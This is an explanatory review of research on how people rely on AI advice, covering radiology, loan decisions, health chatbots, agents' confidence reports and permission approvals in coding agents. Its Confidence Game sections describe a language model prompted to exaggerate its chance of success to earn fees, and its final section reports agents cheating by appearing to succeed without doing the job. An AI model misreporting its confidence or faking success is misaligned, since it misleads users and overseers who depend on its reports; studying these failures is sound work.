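The average effect combines gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a finding a probability close to zero, and worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range. They also did better when they had been unsure, and worse when they had been confident that a finding was absent. Someone who used the AI's predictions correctly would not do worse on average by seeing them, in any part of the range, because they could ignore any prediction that was uninformative.

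The AI's lead over radiologists depends on the standard used to judge them. When Agarwal and colleagues used the average reading of the other participants instead of the specialists' verdict, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. That standard favours the radiologists, since it is based on readings the participants made without AI. The finding that the AI's predictions didn't help radiologists on average is more certain, because by this standard the predictions made their readings slightly worse.

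### Giving the AI too little weight

To find out what went wrong, the researchers compared the radiologists with a Bayesian who works in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The Bayesian multiplies their own odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the AI's prediction is among patients who have the finding than among those who do not, given what the radiologist already knows. In the model, a real radiologist's odds are

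(own odds)<sup>*d*</sup> × (likelihood ratio)<sup>*b*</sup>.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists gave the AI's prediction a weight (*b*) of 0.26, far less than the 0.88 (*d*) they gave their own reading. A Bayesian would give both a weight of 1. The examples below round *b* to 0.25 and *d* to 1.

Radiologists also need a threshold for recommending follow-up, which works like the reliance threshold. The radiologists' recommendations implied that the typical radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed finding, which makes follow-up worthwhile when the probability of the finding is above one-third.

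Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 10%, and the AI makes a prediction that is 16 times as common among patients with the finding as among those without it. Her odds should rise from 1:9 to 16:9, or 64%, and she should recommend follow-up. If she under-relies on the AI by giving its prediction a quarter of its proper weight, she multiplies her odds by the fourth root of 16, which is 2. Her odds then rise only to 2:9, or 18%, and she doesn't recommend follow-up.

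However, giving the AI too little weight can't explain why it sometimes made radiologists' decisions worse. A radiologist who makes only this mistake adjusts her judgment in the right direction, but not far enough. Whenever the AI changes her decision, a Bayesian with the same information would have made the same change, so the AI helps her less than it could but doesn't make her decisions worse.

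### Counting the same evidence twice

The second error is that radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they have already seen, although both are based on the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, and a radiologist notices a faint shadow that is four times as common among those who do. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%, which is just below the threshold for follow-up. The AI also predicts 31%, entirely because of the same shadow, so she should stay at 31%. If she treats the prediction as separate evidence, she multiplies her odds by four again and reaches 16:9, or 64%. If she makes this mistake but also gives the AI only a quarter of its proper weight, she still reaches about 39% and recommends a follow-up that she would rightly have decided against without the AI. She then over-relies on the AI in this case, even though she gives it too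 little weight in general.

This error explains why predictions in the middle of the range did harm. The two findings were present in only about 15% of cases, so a prediction of 30% looks like evidence for a finding to anyone who forgets what is already visible on the X-ray. On average, predictions between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates when they should have lowered them.

A radiologist can even revise their estimate in the wrong direction after seeing the AI's prediction. If a shadow is so striking that the AI would normally give the finding a 70% probability, a prediction of 30% is evidence against the finding. A radiologist who compares the 30% only with the usual 15% will take it as evidence for the finding.

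Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' assessments by how the AI's evidence would look to someone who treated it as independent:

| How the AI's evidence would look | Share of assessments | Change in distance from the specialists' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no stronger than it really is | 25% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but stronger than it really is | 52% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

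A quarter of the assessments improved a lot, but smaller losses in the rest cancelled out the gain. These shares are approximate because the sorting relies on a statistical estimate of what each prediction added. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain by underweighting alone.

The two errors partly offset each other. In the example with the shadow, underweighting kept the radiologist's estimate at 39% instead of 64%. Training that only encouraged radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore help in the first example and cause further harm in the second. Radiologists would also need to learn to consider what the AI could have detected that they had not.

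Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists updated their beliefs badly or misunderstood the AI. If they never considered that its predictions might overlap with their own readings, they had a misspecified prior, and seeing more cases would not by itself correct it. They had all seen fifty example X-rays with the AI's predictions before they began, but this evidently wasn't enough.

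### Dividing the cases

If radiologists misuse the AI's predictions, a hospital could stop showing them the predictions. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if a computer used each prediction to assign the case to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist with the AI. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 with or without the AI's predictions, since the predictions did not save time.

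The best division of cases between radiologists and the AI depends on how much harm a missed finding does. For cloudy areas in the lungs, if a missed finding costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case, because a radiologist's time costs more than it is worth. If a missed finding is so costly that time hardly matters, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI. If radiologists used the predictions correctly, they should work with the AI far more often.

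A radiologist working alone took 2.8 minutes per patient and made errors as harmful as 12.4 missed findings per 100 cases. The division of work with the fewest errors would do less harm and save $4.90 per patient. These are calculations from the experiment's data, and the study did not test the arrangement in a hospital.

There are practical problems too. The calculation deals with one finding at a time, but if a radiologist has to check the same X-ray for a broken rib anyway, letting the AI decide about the lungs saves little time. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they received only the cases the AI found unclear. Most approved medical AI tools support a doctor's decision instead of replacing it, so the AI often couldn't decide alone.

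### Showing less of the prediction

When a person has to make the final decision, giving them less information may help. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose telling the person only whether the AI's probability is above or below a well-chosen threshold, instead of showing the exact number.

Suppose half of all loan applicants repay on time, and a bank should approve anyone whose chance of doing so is above 50%. A loan officer reads an application and estimates the chance at one-third. The AI, which uses the same application and additional information, estimates 55%. Since the officer knows nothing that the AI's estimate leaves out, she should accept the 55% and approve the loan. If she instead treats the two estimates as independent, she multiplies her odds of 1 to 2 by the AI's odds of 11 to 9, gets a 38% chance and refuses the loan.

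Now suppose she sees only that the AI's estimate is above 50%, and that 80% of applicants in that group repay. She multiplies odds of 1 to 2 by 4 to 1, gets 2 to 1, or 67%, and approves. The vaguer message leads to the right decision because it groups a borderline case with stronger ones.

The vaguer message can also do harm. If the officer starts at 10% and the AI gives 95%, seeing the exact figure raises her estimate to 68%, and she approves. The vaguer message raises it to only 31%, and she refuses. Whether the vaguer message helps overall depends on how common each kind of case is.

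Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this in late 2024 with 149 US loan specialists, who had twelve years of experience on average. Each judged fifty real applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned ten cents for every correct decision. The researchers knew which applicants had repaid on time.

| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and the AI's exact probability | 70% |
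| Application and whether the AI was above 30% | 69% |
| Application and whether the AI was above 50% | 74% |
| Application and whether the AI was above 70% | 67% |

The 50% threshold, chosen in advance on the basis of the theory, was the only one that clearly helped. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with it than with the exact probability. Approving every application would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the AI would have been right 82% of the time. Even with the 50% threshold, the specialists still overruled the AI and were right much less often than it was.

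People may also need different thresholds. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate from the specialists' past decisions that personalized thresholds would raise accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points, but they have not yet shown this in an experiment.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that coarser signals didn't help people recruited online to check facts, according to Dreyfuss and Hoong. The loan experiment also doesn't show that coarser signals would help radiologists. The loan specialists had no useful information beyond the AI's, so anything that made them follow the AI more was likely to help. But radiologists have the patient's history, and a message that pushed them towards the AI could make them disregard that history.

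### Health workers who followed bad advice

The radiologists' main problem was combining two estimates. Community health workers in India had the simpler choice of whether to follow a chatbot's advice, and they mostly made the opposite mistake.

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, 2026) showed 61 health workers in rural Rajasthan four mock-up chatbot conversations each, on topics such as when to give a vaccine or what to do if a family resists a hospital birth. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. The researchers also varied how the chatbot framed its answers. One version reported what most local health workers do, another told the story of a single colleague, a third cited the health department, and a fourth just gave the information.

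| Apparent source of the advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 55% |
| Most local colleagues | 79% | 69% |
| One colleague's story | 86% | 94% |
| Health department | 90% | 8% |

Each percentage is based on only 25 to 39 answers, but the difference between the last two rows is unlikely to be due to chance. Workers said that the official tone made them stop and compare the advice with their training, while a colleague's story felt like confirmation. In a separate comparison, they liked the health department's version least and the colleague's version most, so a developer who chose by popularity would have picked the version that misled people most.

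### Whether rejecting good advice is safer

Wadhwa and colleagues argue that designers should worry about over-reliance first, because a worker who accepts wrong advice may give the wrong dose. If she rejects correct advice, she relies on her training, her supervisor and her colleagues instead, so she is at worst no better off than without the chatbot.

This is a good argument for questions about doses, where a chatbot can cause a harm that would not otherwise have happened. But it compares the harm from single mistakes, and total harm also depends on how often each kind occurs. Across all four versions, workers rejected 15% of correct advice and followed 60% of wrong advice. If they did the same with a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, out of 100 answers they would reject about 14 good ones and follow 3 bad ones. The two kinds of mistake would do equal harm in total if following a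 bad answer were nearly five times as harmful as rejecting a good one. The difference may well be that large for doses, but this is less obvious for advice about when to send someone to hospital.

The argument also depends on ordinary care being reasonably good, and in the radiology experiment it was often the worse option. When the AI put the chance of a finding below 20%, its predictions were closer to the specialists' verdict than the radiologists' assessments were, whether or not the radiologists had seen the AI's predictions. A radiologist who rejects a correct low prediction goes back to a less accurate reading, and the patient may have unnecessary tests or treatment.

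Ordinary care can be dangerous for the health workers' patients too. Wadhwa and colleagues note that these workers often have limited training and wait a long time for expert advice, and they give a missed referral for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as an example of what can go wrong. Suppose a worker on her own would refer 70 out of 100 women who need a referral, and a chatbot would advise it for 90. If she ignores the chatbot, 30 women go without a referral, which is 20 more than if she always followed it, and those 20 would not appear in a count of harm done by AI.

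The reliance threshold is higher where a failure could mean an overdose and lower where ordinary care is poor. A health worker could therefore reasonably demand more certainty from a chatbot before giving a drug than before sending a woman to hospital.

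## AI agents that report their own confidence

A health worker who sets a different threshold for each kind of decision needs to know how likely the AI is to be right in each case. An AI agent could provide this information by stating its chance of success on every task. Users could then compare that number with their reliance threshold, without having to learn where the agent is reliable.

Reporting confidence works only if the numbers are accurate. Current agents are often overconfident, and an agent that earns a fee whenever someone uses it has a reason to exaggerate its confidence. If it does, even a user who understands exactly how it exaggerates can lose much of the benefit of having the agent.

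### What a good confidence report looks like

An agent is calibrated if its stated chances of success match its results. For example, it should succeed at 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) applies this definition to the outcome of the whole task, because several actions may be correct at any one step.

An agent's confidence reports can be calibrated and still be useless for deciding which jobs to hand over. If the office manager's agent reported its average success rate of 70% for every spreadsheet and leaflet, it would be perfectly calibrated over an even mix, but she couldn't use its reports to tell which jobs it was more likely to get right. If it instead reported 99% for spreadsheets and 80% for leaflets, it would be overconfident about both, but its reports would be more useful because she could learn how often it succeeds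 when it gives each number.

Researchers therefore also measure how well stated confidence separates successes from failures. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

### How accurate current models are

In August 2026, for *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. It gave itself an average chance of 62% on the 87 problems that remained after checks, but it solved nine of them, or 10%. It was better at ranking the problems by how likely it was to solve them, scoring 71%. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70.

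Part of this overconfidence may come from how the model chose the problems. Anyone who picks the tasks with the highest estimates will pick many that they have overestimated, even if their estimates are right on average. But coding agents were also badly overconfident on tasks they had not chosen. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks, then asked another copy of the same model how likely the finished code was to be correct. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate and achieved 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%.

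Seeing the finished code may have made the predictions worse. In one case, an agent that had seen only the task gave a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewing agent gave 82% after reading plausible-looking code, but the code failed. Across all three models, predictions made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than those made afterwards, though the differences could be due to chance.

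On simpler questions, models differ a lot in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated unless the evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident overall. A user who has learned to discount one model's confidence could therefore undertrust the next.

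### Whether showing confidence improves decisions

People can learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence if they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's stated confidence on 50 questions and had them guess whether each of its answers was right. People shown an overconfident AI guessed correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. People had more trouble with an AI that was more likely to be wrong when its confidence was higher, and 44% of those shown this AI never learned to do much better than chance.

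This signal was unusually easy to learn from. Someone who read the AI's confidence perfectly could have judged 97% of its answers correctly. By contrast, GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions about finished code ranked successes above failures only 58% of the time. With a signal that weak, no amount of feedback would help people much.

Experiments on showing people an AI's confidence have had mixed results. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) found that people made better decisions with calibrated uncertainty estimates than with predictions alone. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people followed confident advice more often but did not make better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In the trivia games, Gor and colleagues found that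 an agent's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether teams switched to its answer.

Confidence may be more useful for deciding who should handle a case. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They measured its confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and counting how often it reached the same verdict, rather than by asking how confident it was. The AI alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged the 280 sentences on which the AI's verdicts were least consistent.

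Showing people the AI's verdict and confidence on those 280 sentences did not significantly improve their accuracy, and they did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. Showing them only its search results and quotations raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

### The Confidence Game

All these studies treat a wrong confidence report as an error. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) ask what happens if an agent knows its chance of success and chooses what to report.

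In their model, a completed task is worth *r* to the user. She can do it herself, which always works but costs her effort *e*, or pay the agent a smaller fee *c* to try. Doing it herself leaves her with *r* − *e*. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, delegating leaves her with *rp* − *c* on average. Delegating is therefore better when

*p* > 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*.

If *r* is 10, *e* is 4 and *c* is 1, she gets 6 by doing the task herself and 10*p* − 1 by delegating, so her reliance threshold is 0.7.

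The agent can detect whether a task is easy or hard for it. Suppose it succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, and the user should delegate only the easy ones. The agent can report either success rate for a task. An honest agent always reports the true rate, while a strategic agent reports whichever rate earns it the most in fees, and it is paid even when it fails. Agents also differ in ability, which is how often a task is easy for them.

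The user does not know the agent's honesty or ability, and she sees a task's outcome only if she delegates it. The game has two rounds, and she uses what she learned in the first round in the second.

### Why honest reporting breaks down

In the second round, a strategic agent has no future fees to protect, so it will always report high confidence if the user delegates only after a high report.

The prospect of another round doesn't make honesty stable either. Suppose all agents reported honestly in the first round and the user expected this. She would take every high report to mean an easy task and every failure to be bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A strategic agent could then report high on a hard task, collect the fee and fail without damaging its reputation. Honest reporting can therefore be an equilibrium only where the report doesn't affect the agent's income.

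How much a strategic agent exaggerates depends on what a failure would cost it. If the user trusts it so much that she would use it again even after a failure, it always reports high. If one failure would end her trust, it has to weigh the current fee against the next. Let δ be the weight it puts on the first round and 1 − δ the weight on the second. Exaggerating on a hard task gains the current fee, but there is an 85% chance of failing and losing the next one. It pays to do so every time if

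δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ),

which means a δ above about 0.46. An agent that cares less about the present exaggerates only some of the time. It can't stop altogether, because the user would then go back to excusing failures, and exaggerating would again cost nothing.

An agent may also under-report its confidence, but only if the user thinks most agents are strategic. She might then read the reports backwards, delegating after a low report and refusing after a high one. A strategic agent would report low on an easy task to get the work. On a hard task it would sometimes report high, so that she refuses and never sees it fail. Honest agents make this reversal harder to sustain because they report high on every easy task. Arghal and colleagues prove that the reversal can't happen if the user thinks at least half of agents are honest, whatever the fee.

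### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues then had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, play the agent in the first round. They told it whether its chance of success was 85% or 15%, so it couldn't be mistaken about its own ability. They also told it what the user believed about its honesty and ability, and how much weight to put on each round. The values they chose for the task, effort and fee gave the user a threshold of 0.6.

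Over about 4,000 trials, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. The table shows how often it exaggerated on hard tasks in situations where the user would trust a high report:

| Weight on the first round | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust would survive a failure: theory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust would survive a failure: model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
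| Trust would not survive a failure: theory | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| Trust would not survive a failure: model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |

The model exaggerated more when the first round mattered most, but it behaved as if the user might stop trusting it after any failure. It also predicted that she would accept a high report only 68% of the time in situations where she always would. The close match in the lower left of the table is partly a coincidence, because below the cutoff the theory's rates for individual situations range from 14% to 93%, while the model's stayed between 52% and 62%. A model that predicted the user's choices more accurately might exaggerate more.

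In a second test, the model had to answer real multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimate its chance of being right. When asked plainly, it stated 82% confidence on average and was right 73% of the time. Inside the game, it stated 86% and was right 67% of the time. Its overconfidence doubled, but mostly because of a drop in accuracy that the researchers could not explain. The clearer sign of distortion is that its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. The gap between its average confidence in right answers and in wrong ones fell from 29 percentage points to 14.

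### What the user loses

Arghal and colleagues measure the harm by comparing the user's outcomes with no agent, with an honest agent, and with the mix of honest and strategic agents she expects. The difference between the first two is what she could gain by delegating. A user who takes the agents' reports at face value loses 68% of that gain on average.

A one-round example shows why understanding the agent recovers only part of the loss. Suppose a user has 100 tasks, half of them easy, with the values that gave a threshold of 0.7. If she does them all herself, she gets 600. With honest agents, she delegates the 50 easy tasks for 7.5 each and does the hard ones herself for 6 each, for a total of 675. Each hard task she delegates by mistake brings her 0.5 instead of 6. The table is based on the assumption that strategic agents exaggerate on 56% of hard tasks.

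| Share of honest agents | Total if she believes every report | Total if she knows how often agents exaggerate | Loss if she believes every report | Part that knowledge can't recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 675 | 675 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 644 | 644 | 31 | 31 |
| 50% | 598 | 600 | 77 | 75 |
| 20% | 552 | 600 | 123 | 75 |

When 80% of agents are honest, she should still delegate after every high report, so knowing about the exaggeration doesn't change her decision. When only 20% are honest, she is better off not using agents. This saves her 48, but she still misses out on the 75 that honest reports would have brought.

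Arghal and colleagues calculate that 71% of the loss in the situations they tested is of this unrecoverable kind. This unrecoverable loss equals about 48% of the possible gain from delegation, and better understanding could recover only about 20% of that possible gain.

Correcting users' beliefs about an agent can't make up for confidence reports that fail to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. If an agent adds 20 points to every report, a user who learns this can subtract them, as the people in Li and Steyvers's experiment learned to do. But if it reports 85% for both an easy task and a hard one, she can't tell from the reports which is the hard one, even if she knows exactly how often the agent exaggerates. She needs reports that differ between the two tasks, or another source of information.

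Knowing how strategic agents report their confidence can leave a user worse off if her other beliefs about agents are wrong. In one calculation, all agents were strategic, but users believed that some were honest and that many were not very able. When more than 73% of agents were in fact able, users who knew how strategic agents report refused so much good work that they did worse than users who believed every report.

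### How far the result carries

The model's motive in this test came from the researchers' prompt, which called the model "STRATEGIC", said it would earn 0.10 only if the user delegated, and told it to maximise its earnings. The test doesn't show that deployed agents have this motive. Arghal and colleagues think that tuning a model to please users could unintentionally create something similar, but they did not test this. The coding agents' overconfidence isn't evidence of such a motive either, since those agents had no stated reason to exaggerate and may simply have misjudged their work.

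The exact figures also depend on the set-up. When the prompt for the same task was worded differently, the model exaggerated on 56% to 86% of hard tasks, and a trusting user lost up to 85% of the possible gain. All these figures come from one fairly old model. About two-thirds of the 68% loss comes from the second round, which the model never played. The researchers assumed that every strategic agent would exaggerate on all hard tasks in that round, as the theory predicts for a final round.

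The game's second round only roughly represents the months that real users may spend with an agent. Real users can also test an agent on a task to learn about it, which the user in the game never does, and they can read other people's reviews. Both should make exaggeration riskier for the agent.

The argument also depends on how the company charges. A company that charges for each task earns more from every extra use, but one that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the extra computing without earning more. The flat-fee company might prefer its agent to turn down difficult work, provided customers still renew. The argument therefore applies most directly to agents whose developers earn more when people use them more.

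### Paying for accurate reports

One remedy is to reward agents for stating their confidence accurately. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower scores are better. An agent with a 60% chance of success has an expected score of 0.24 if it reports 60% and 0.33 if it reports 90%. If the penalty is based on this score, the agent does best by reporting its actual chance of success.

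That changes if the same report also decides whether the agent gets the work. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, prove that some agents will then exaggerate under any rule that approves exactly the right ones. But the user can allow for this by raising the bar. With a Brier penalty, the bar should be

reliance threshold + √(value of approval to the agent / size of the penalty).

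Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and approval is worth 0.04 times the penalty for a completely confident failure. The bar is then 0.9. An agent with a 75% chance of success will claim 90%, because the exaggeration adds only 0.15², or 0.0225, to its expected penalty, which is less than the 0.04 it gains from approval. For an agent with a 65% chance, the same claim would add 0.25², or 0.0625, so it reports honestly and the user refuses. She makes the right decision both times, although one of the reports is false.

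The penalty must be large enough that an agent whose chance of success is at the threshold would expect to lose at least as much by claiming 100% as it would gain from approval. With a threshold of 0.7, the penalty for failing after claiming 100% must be about 11 times the value of approval, and with a threshold of 0.9, 100 times. The user also has to know how much approval is worth to the agent, and someone has to score every report, including those on tasks she refuses, but in the Confidence Game nobody sees how those tasks would have turned out.

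### Letting someone else estimate the confidence

Someone who earns nothing from delegation could estimate the agent's chance of success instead. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a simple, separate model that estimates this chance from a record of the agent's whole run. On eight benchmarks, the model was better calibrated and better at distinguishing successes from failures than the methods the researchers compared it with.

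A second copy of the same agent is a less promising judge, as Kaddour and colleagues found when they used copies as reviewers. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. With Claude and Gemini, this instruction seemed to lower confidence more for code that failed, though the difference could be chance. With GPT, it lowered confidence about equally for working and failing code, and a simple statistical correction to the original predictions gave much better calibration. That correction only rescales the numbers, though, so it can't separate successes from failures that received the same confidence.

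An outside estimate also has to come early enough to be useful. An estimate based on the whole run can help a user decide whether to accept the result, but it comes too late to help her decide whether to delegate the task, and the agent may already have sent messages or deleted files.

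## Approving the actions of coding agents

Many coding agents can ask for permission before each step, such as editing a file or running a command, because estimating the agent's success afterward is too late to stop it from deleting a file. A developer can answer these requests one by one, approve everything automatically and step in when something looks wrong, or write the code without the agent.

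People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. Approving every step can mean hundreds of decisions a day, and users nearly always approve. In an experiment, people also approved most of the clearly dangerous commands.

### What users of Claude Code do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless users changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent and typically lasts 45 seconds.

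Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action beforehand while experienced users watch and intervene when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed instead that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

The extra interruptions may come from greater use of automatic approval rather than from people becoming more watchful. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by saying no, so they rarely need to interrupt it. Suppose, hypothetically, that people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each step and 21% when they approve automatically. If the share of automatic sessions rose from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate would rise from 5% to 9% with no change in vigilance. Real rates for each way of working would help settle the question.

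Many interruptions are also not about catching mistakes. In 32% of cases, users wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, but in 17% it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who distrusted the agent may also have quit long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if none of them had changed.

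Some of the growth in trust may be justified, because people with correct beliefs about an agent would also step in less as it improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded.

### Trust or habit

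Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This suggests that many of them approve by reflex, but the rate alone can't show it, because it doesn't measure which requests they refuse. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and two developers each refuse 30. Both approve 97%, even if the careful developer refuses nine of the dangerous requests and the careless one refuses only one.

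Anthropic had a research company test whether people refuse dangerous permission requests from coding agents. The 1,053 paid testers worked on code in an artificial environment. Once per session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

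The decline could have a cause other than habit, because someone who has seen fifty harmless requests has some reason to expect another. But anyone who reads a clearly dangerous command and cares about the result should reject it. The testers may have cared less than usual because the code wasn't theirs, so developers protecting their own projects might do better. Anthropic also used these results to support making automatic approval the default, so an independent replication would be useful.

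Human review would have added little to the automated check. The testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed. If they had refused these as often as the other dangerous commands, they would have refused about 17. A company that treated the two safeguards as independent would therefore overestimate how many dangerous commands they catch together.

People whose trust is justified should also refuse more often when an action is riskier, when the agent has recently failed or when a new model replaces the old one, whereas people who approve out of habit would refuse at the same rate. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, though they may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

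### When checking is worth the effort

People can also have good reasons not to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task themselves. Checking is worthwhile when

chance of an error × share of errors caught × gain from correcting one > cost of checking.

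Suppose a correct change to a program gains a developer 100, a faulty one loses 300, and making the change by hand gains 60. A check costs 10 and catches 80% of errors. Correcting an error gains 360, because it turns a loss of 300 into a gain of 60. Checking is worthwhile if the agent fails more than about 3.5% of the time.

If *p* is the agent's success rate, the average values are:

- by hand: 60;
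- delegating and checking: 112*p* − 22;
- delegating without checking: 400*p* − 300.

The developer should work by hand if the agent succeeds less than about 73% of the time, delegate and check its work if it succeeds between 73% and 96.5% of the time, and delegate without checking above that. If she couldn't check its work, she should delegate only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time.

The table shows what happens when the true success rate is 85%:

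| Believed rate | What the developer does | True average value | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Works by hand | 60 | 13 |
| 80% | Delegates and checks | 73 | 0 |
| 95% | Delegates and checks | 73 | 0 |
| 98% | Delegates without checking | 40 | 33 |

Being able to check makes moderate errors of belief harmless here, because any belief between 73% and 96.5% leads to the right choice. Workers who are too poor at spotting errors to benefit from checking don't have this protection. In the paper's main example, a success is worth 8 to the worker and a failure loses 6. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A worker who can't usefully check should do the task by hand if they count the effort as a loss of less than 1.4. That limit falls to 0.7 if they overestimate the AI's success rate by five percentage points, and rises to 2.1 if they underestimate it by five.

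People can also be wrong about how well they check. If the developer caught only 13.6% of errors, like the testers, delegating and checking would bring her 37 on average, less than delegating without checking (40) or working by hand (60). If she thinks she catches 80%, she will delegate and check, and average 23 less per task than she would by hand, even though she judges the agent correctly.

Unchecked use is not always a sign of overtrust, because a worker with correct beliefs may still check less than their employer would want. Suppose a failure costs the developer herself only 20, and her other values stay the same. With an agent that fails 15% of the time, a check saves her 0.15 × 0.8 × 80, or 9.6, which is less than the 10 it costs. She therefore doesn't check, and an employer who bears the full loss of 300 gets 40 per task instead of the 73 it would get if she checked.

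A more capable AI can make a company's results worse, because it can lead workers who are bad at checking to stop doing tasks by hand. The paper suggests paying workers to check when the employer can observe the checking. In its calculations, this led more workers to check, and AI lowered the quality of their work less often.

### How unchecked use protects a wrong belief

The developer who believes the agent succeeds 98% of the time is also unlikely to discover her mistake. Out of 100 changes, 15 are faulty. If only one fault in ten shows up by itself, she notices one or two, which seems to confirm her belief. If she had checked every change, she would have found about twelve.

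Ahana Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 users who face this problem repeatedly. In each round, they solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check the answer. They learn the truth about the AI only by checking, while accepting an answer gives them a weaker and overly optimistic signal. With a poor AI, trust ended at 0.497 on a scale from 0 to 1 when users saw its quality through checking and at 0.534 when they didn't. The difference is small and follows from an assumption about how people learn, so it isn't evidence that real people learn this way.

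Seeing what others did had a much larger effect. Users checked 29% of the time when colleagues' unchecked use had no influence on them, and almost never at the strongest influence tested. In a related test with a poor AI, hard tasks and moderate influence, users checked 4% of the time. Making checking easier raised this only to 12%, while letting users see colleagues check raised it to 100%. But Biswas made the influence of visible checking more than three times as strong as that of unchecked use, and weaker settings had less effect. The result therefore supports making checks visible, but is weaker evidence that everyone would copy them.

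*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) argues that users keep working the same way as long as most outputs seem acceptable, and that their habits can suit each user yet lower standards for everyone.

Anthropic points out that in some fields, checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. Wrong beliefs about agents may not last as long in software, where developers can run the code to check it.

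### When the model changes

Even a belief based on careful checking can go out of date when a new model replaces the old one. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by appearing to succeed without doing the job or by doing something they shouldn't. The share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

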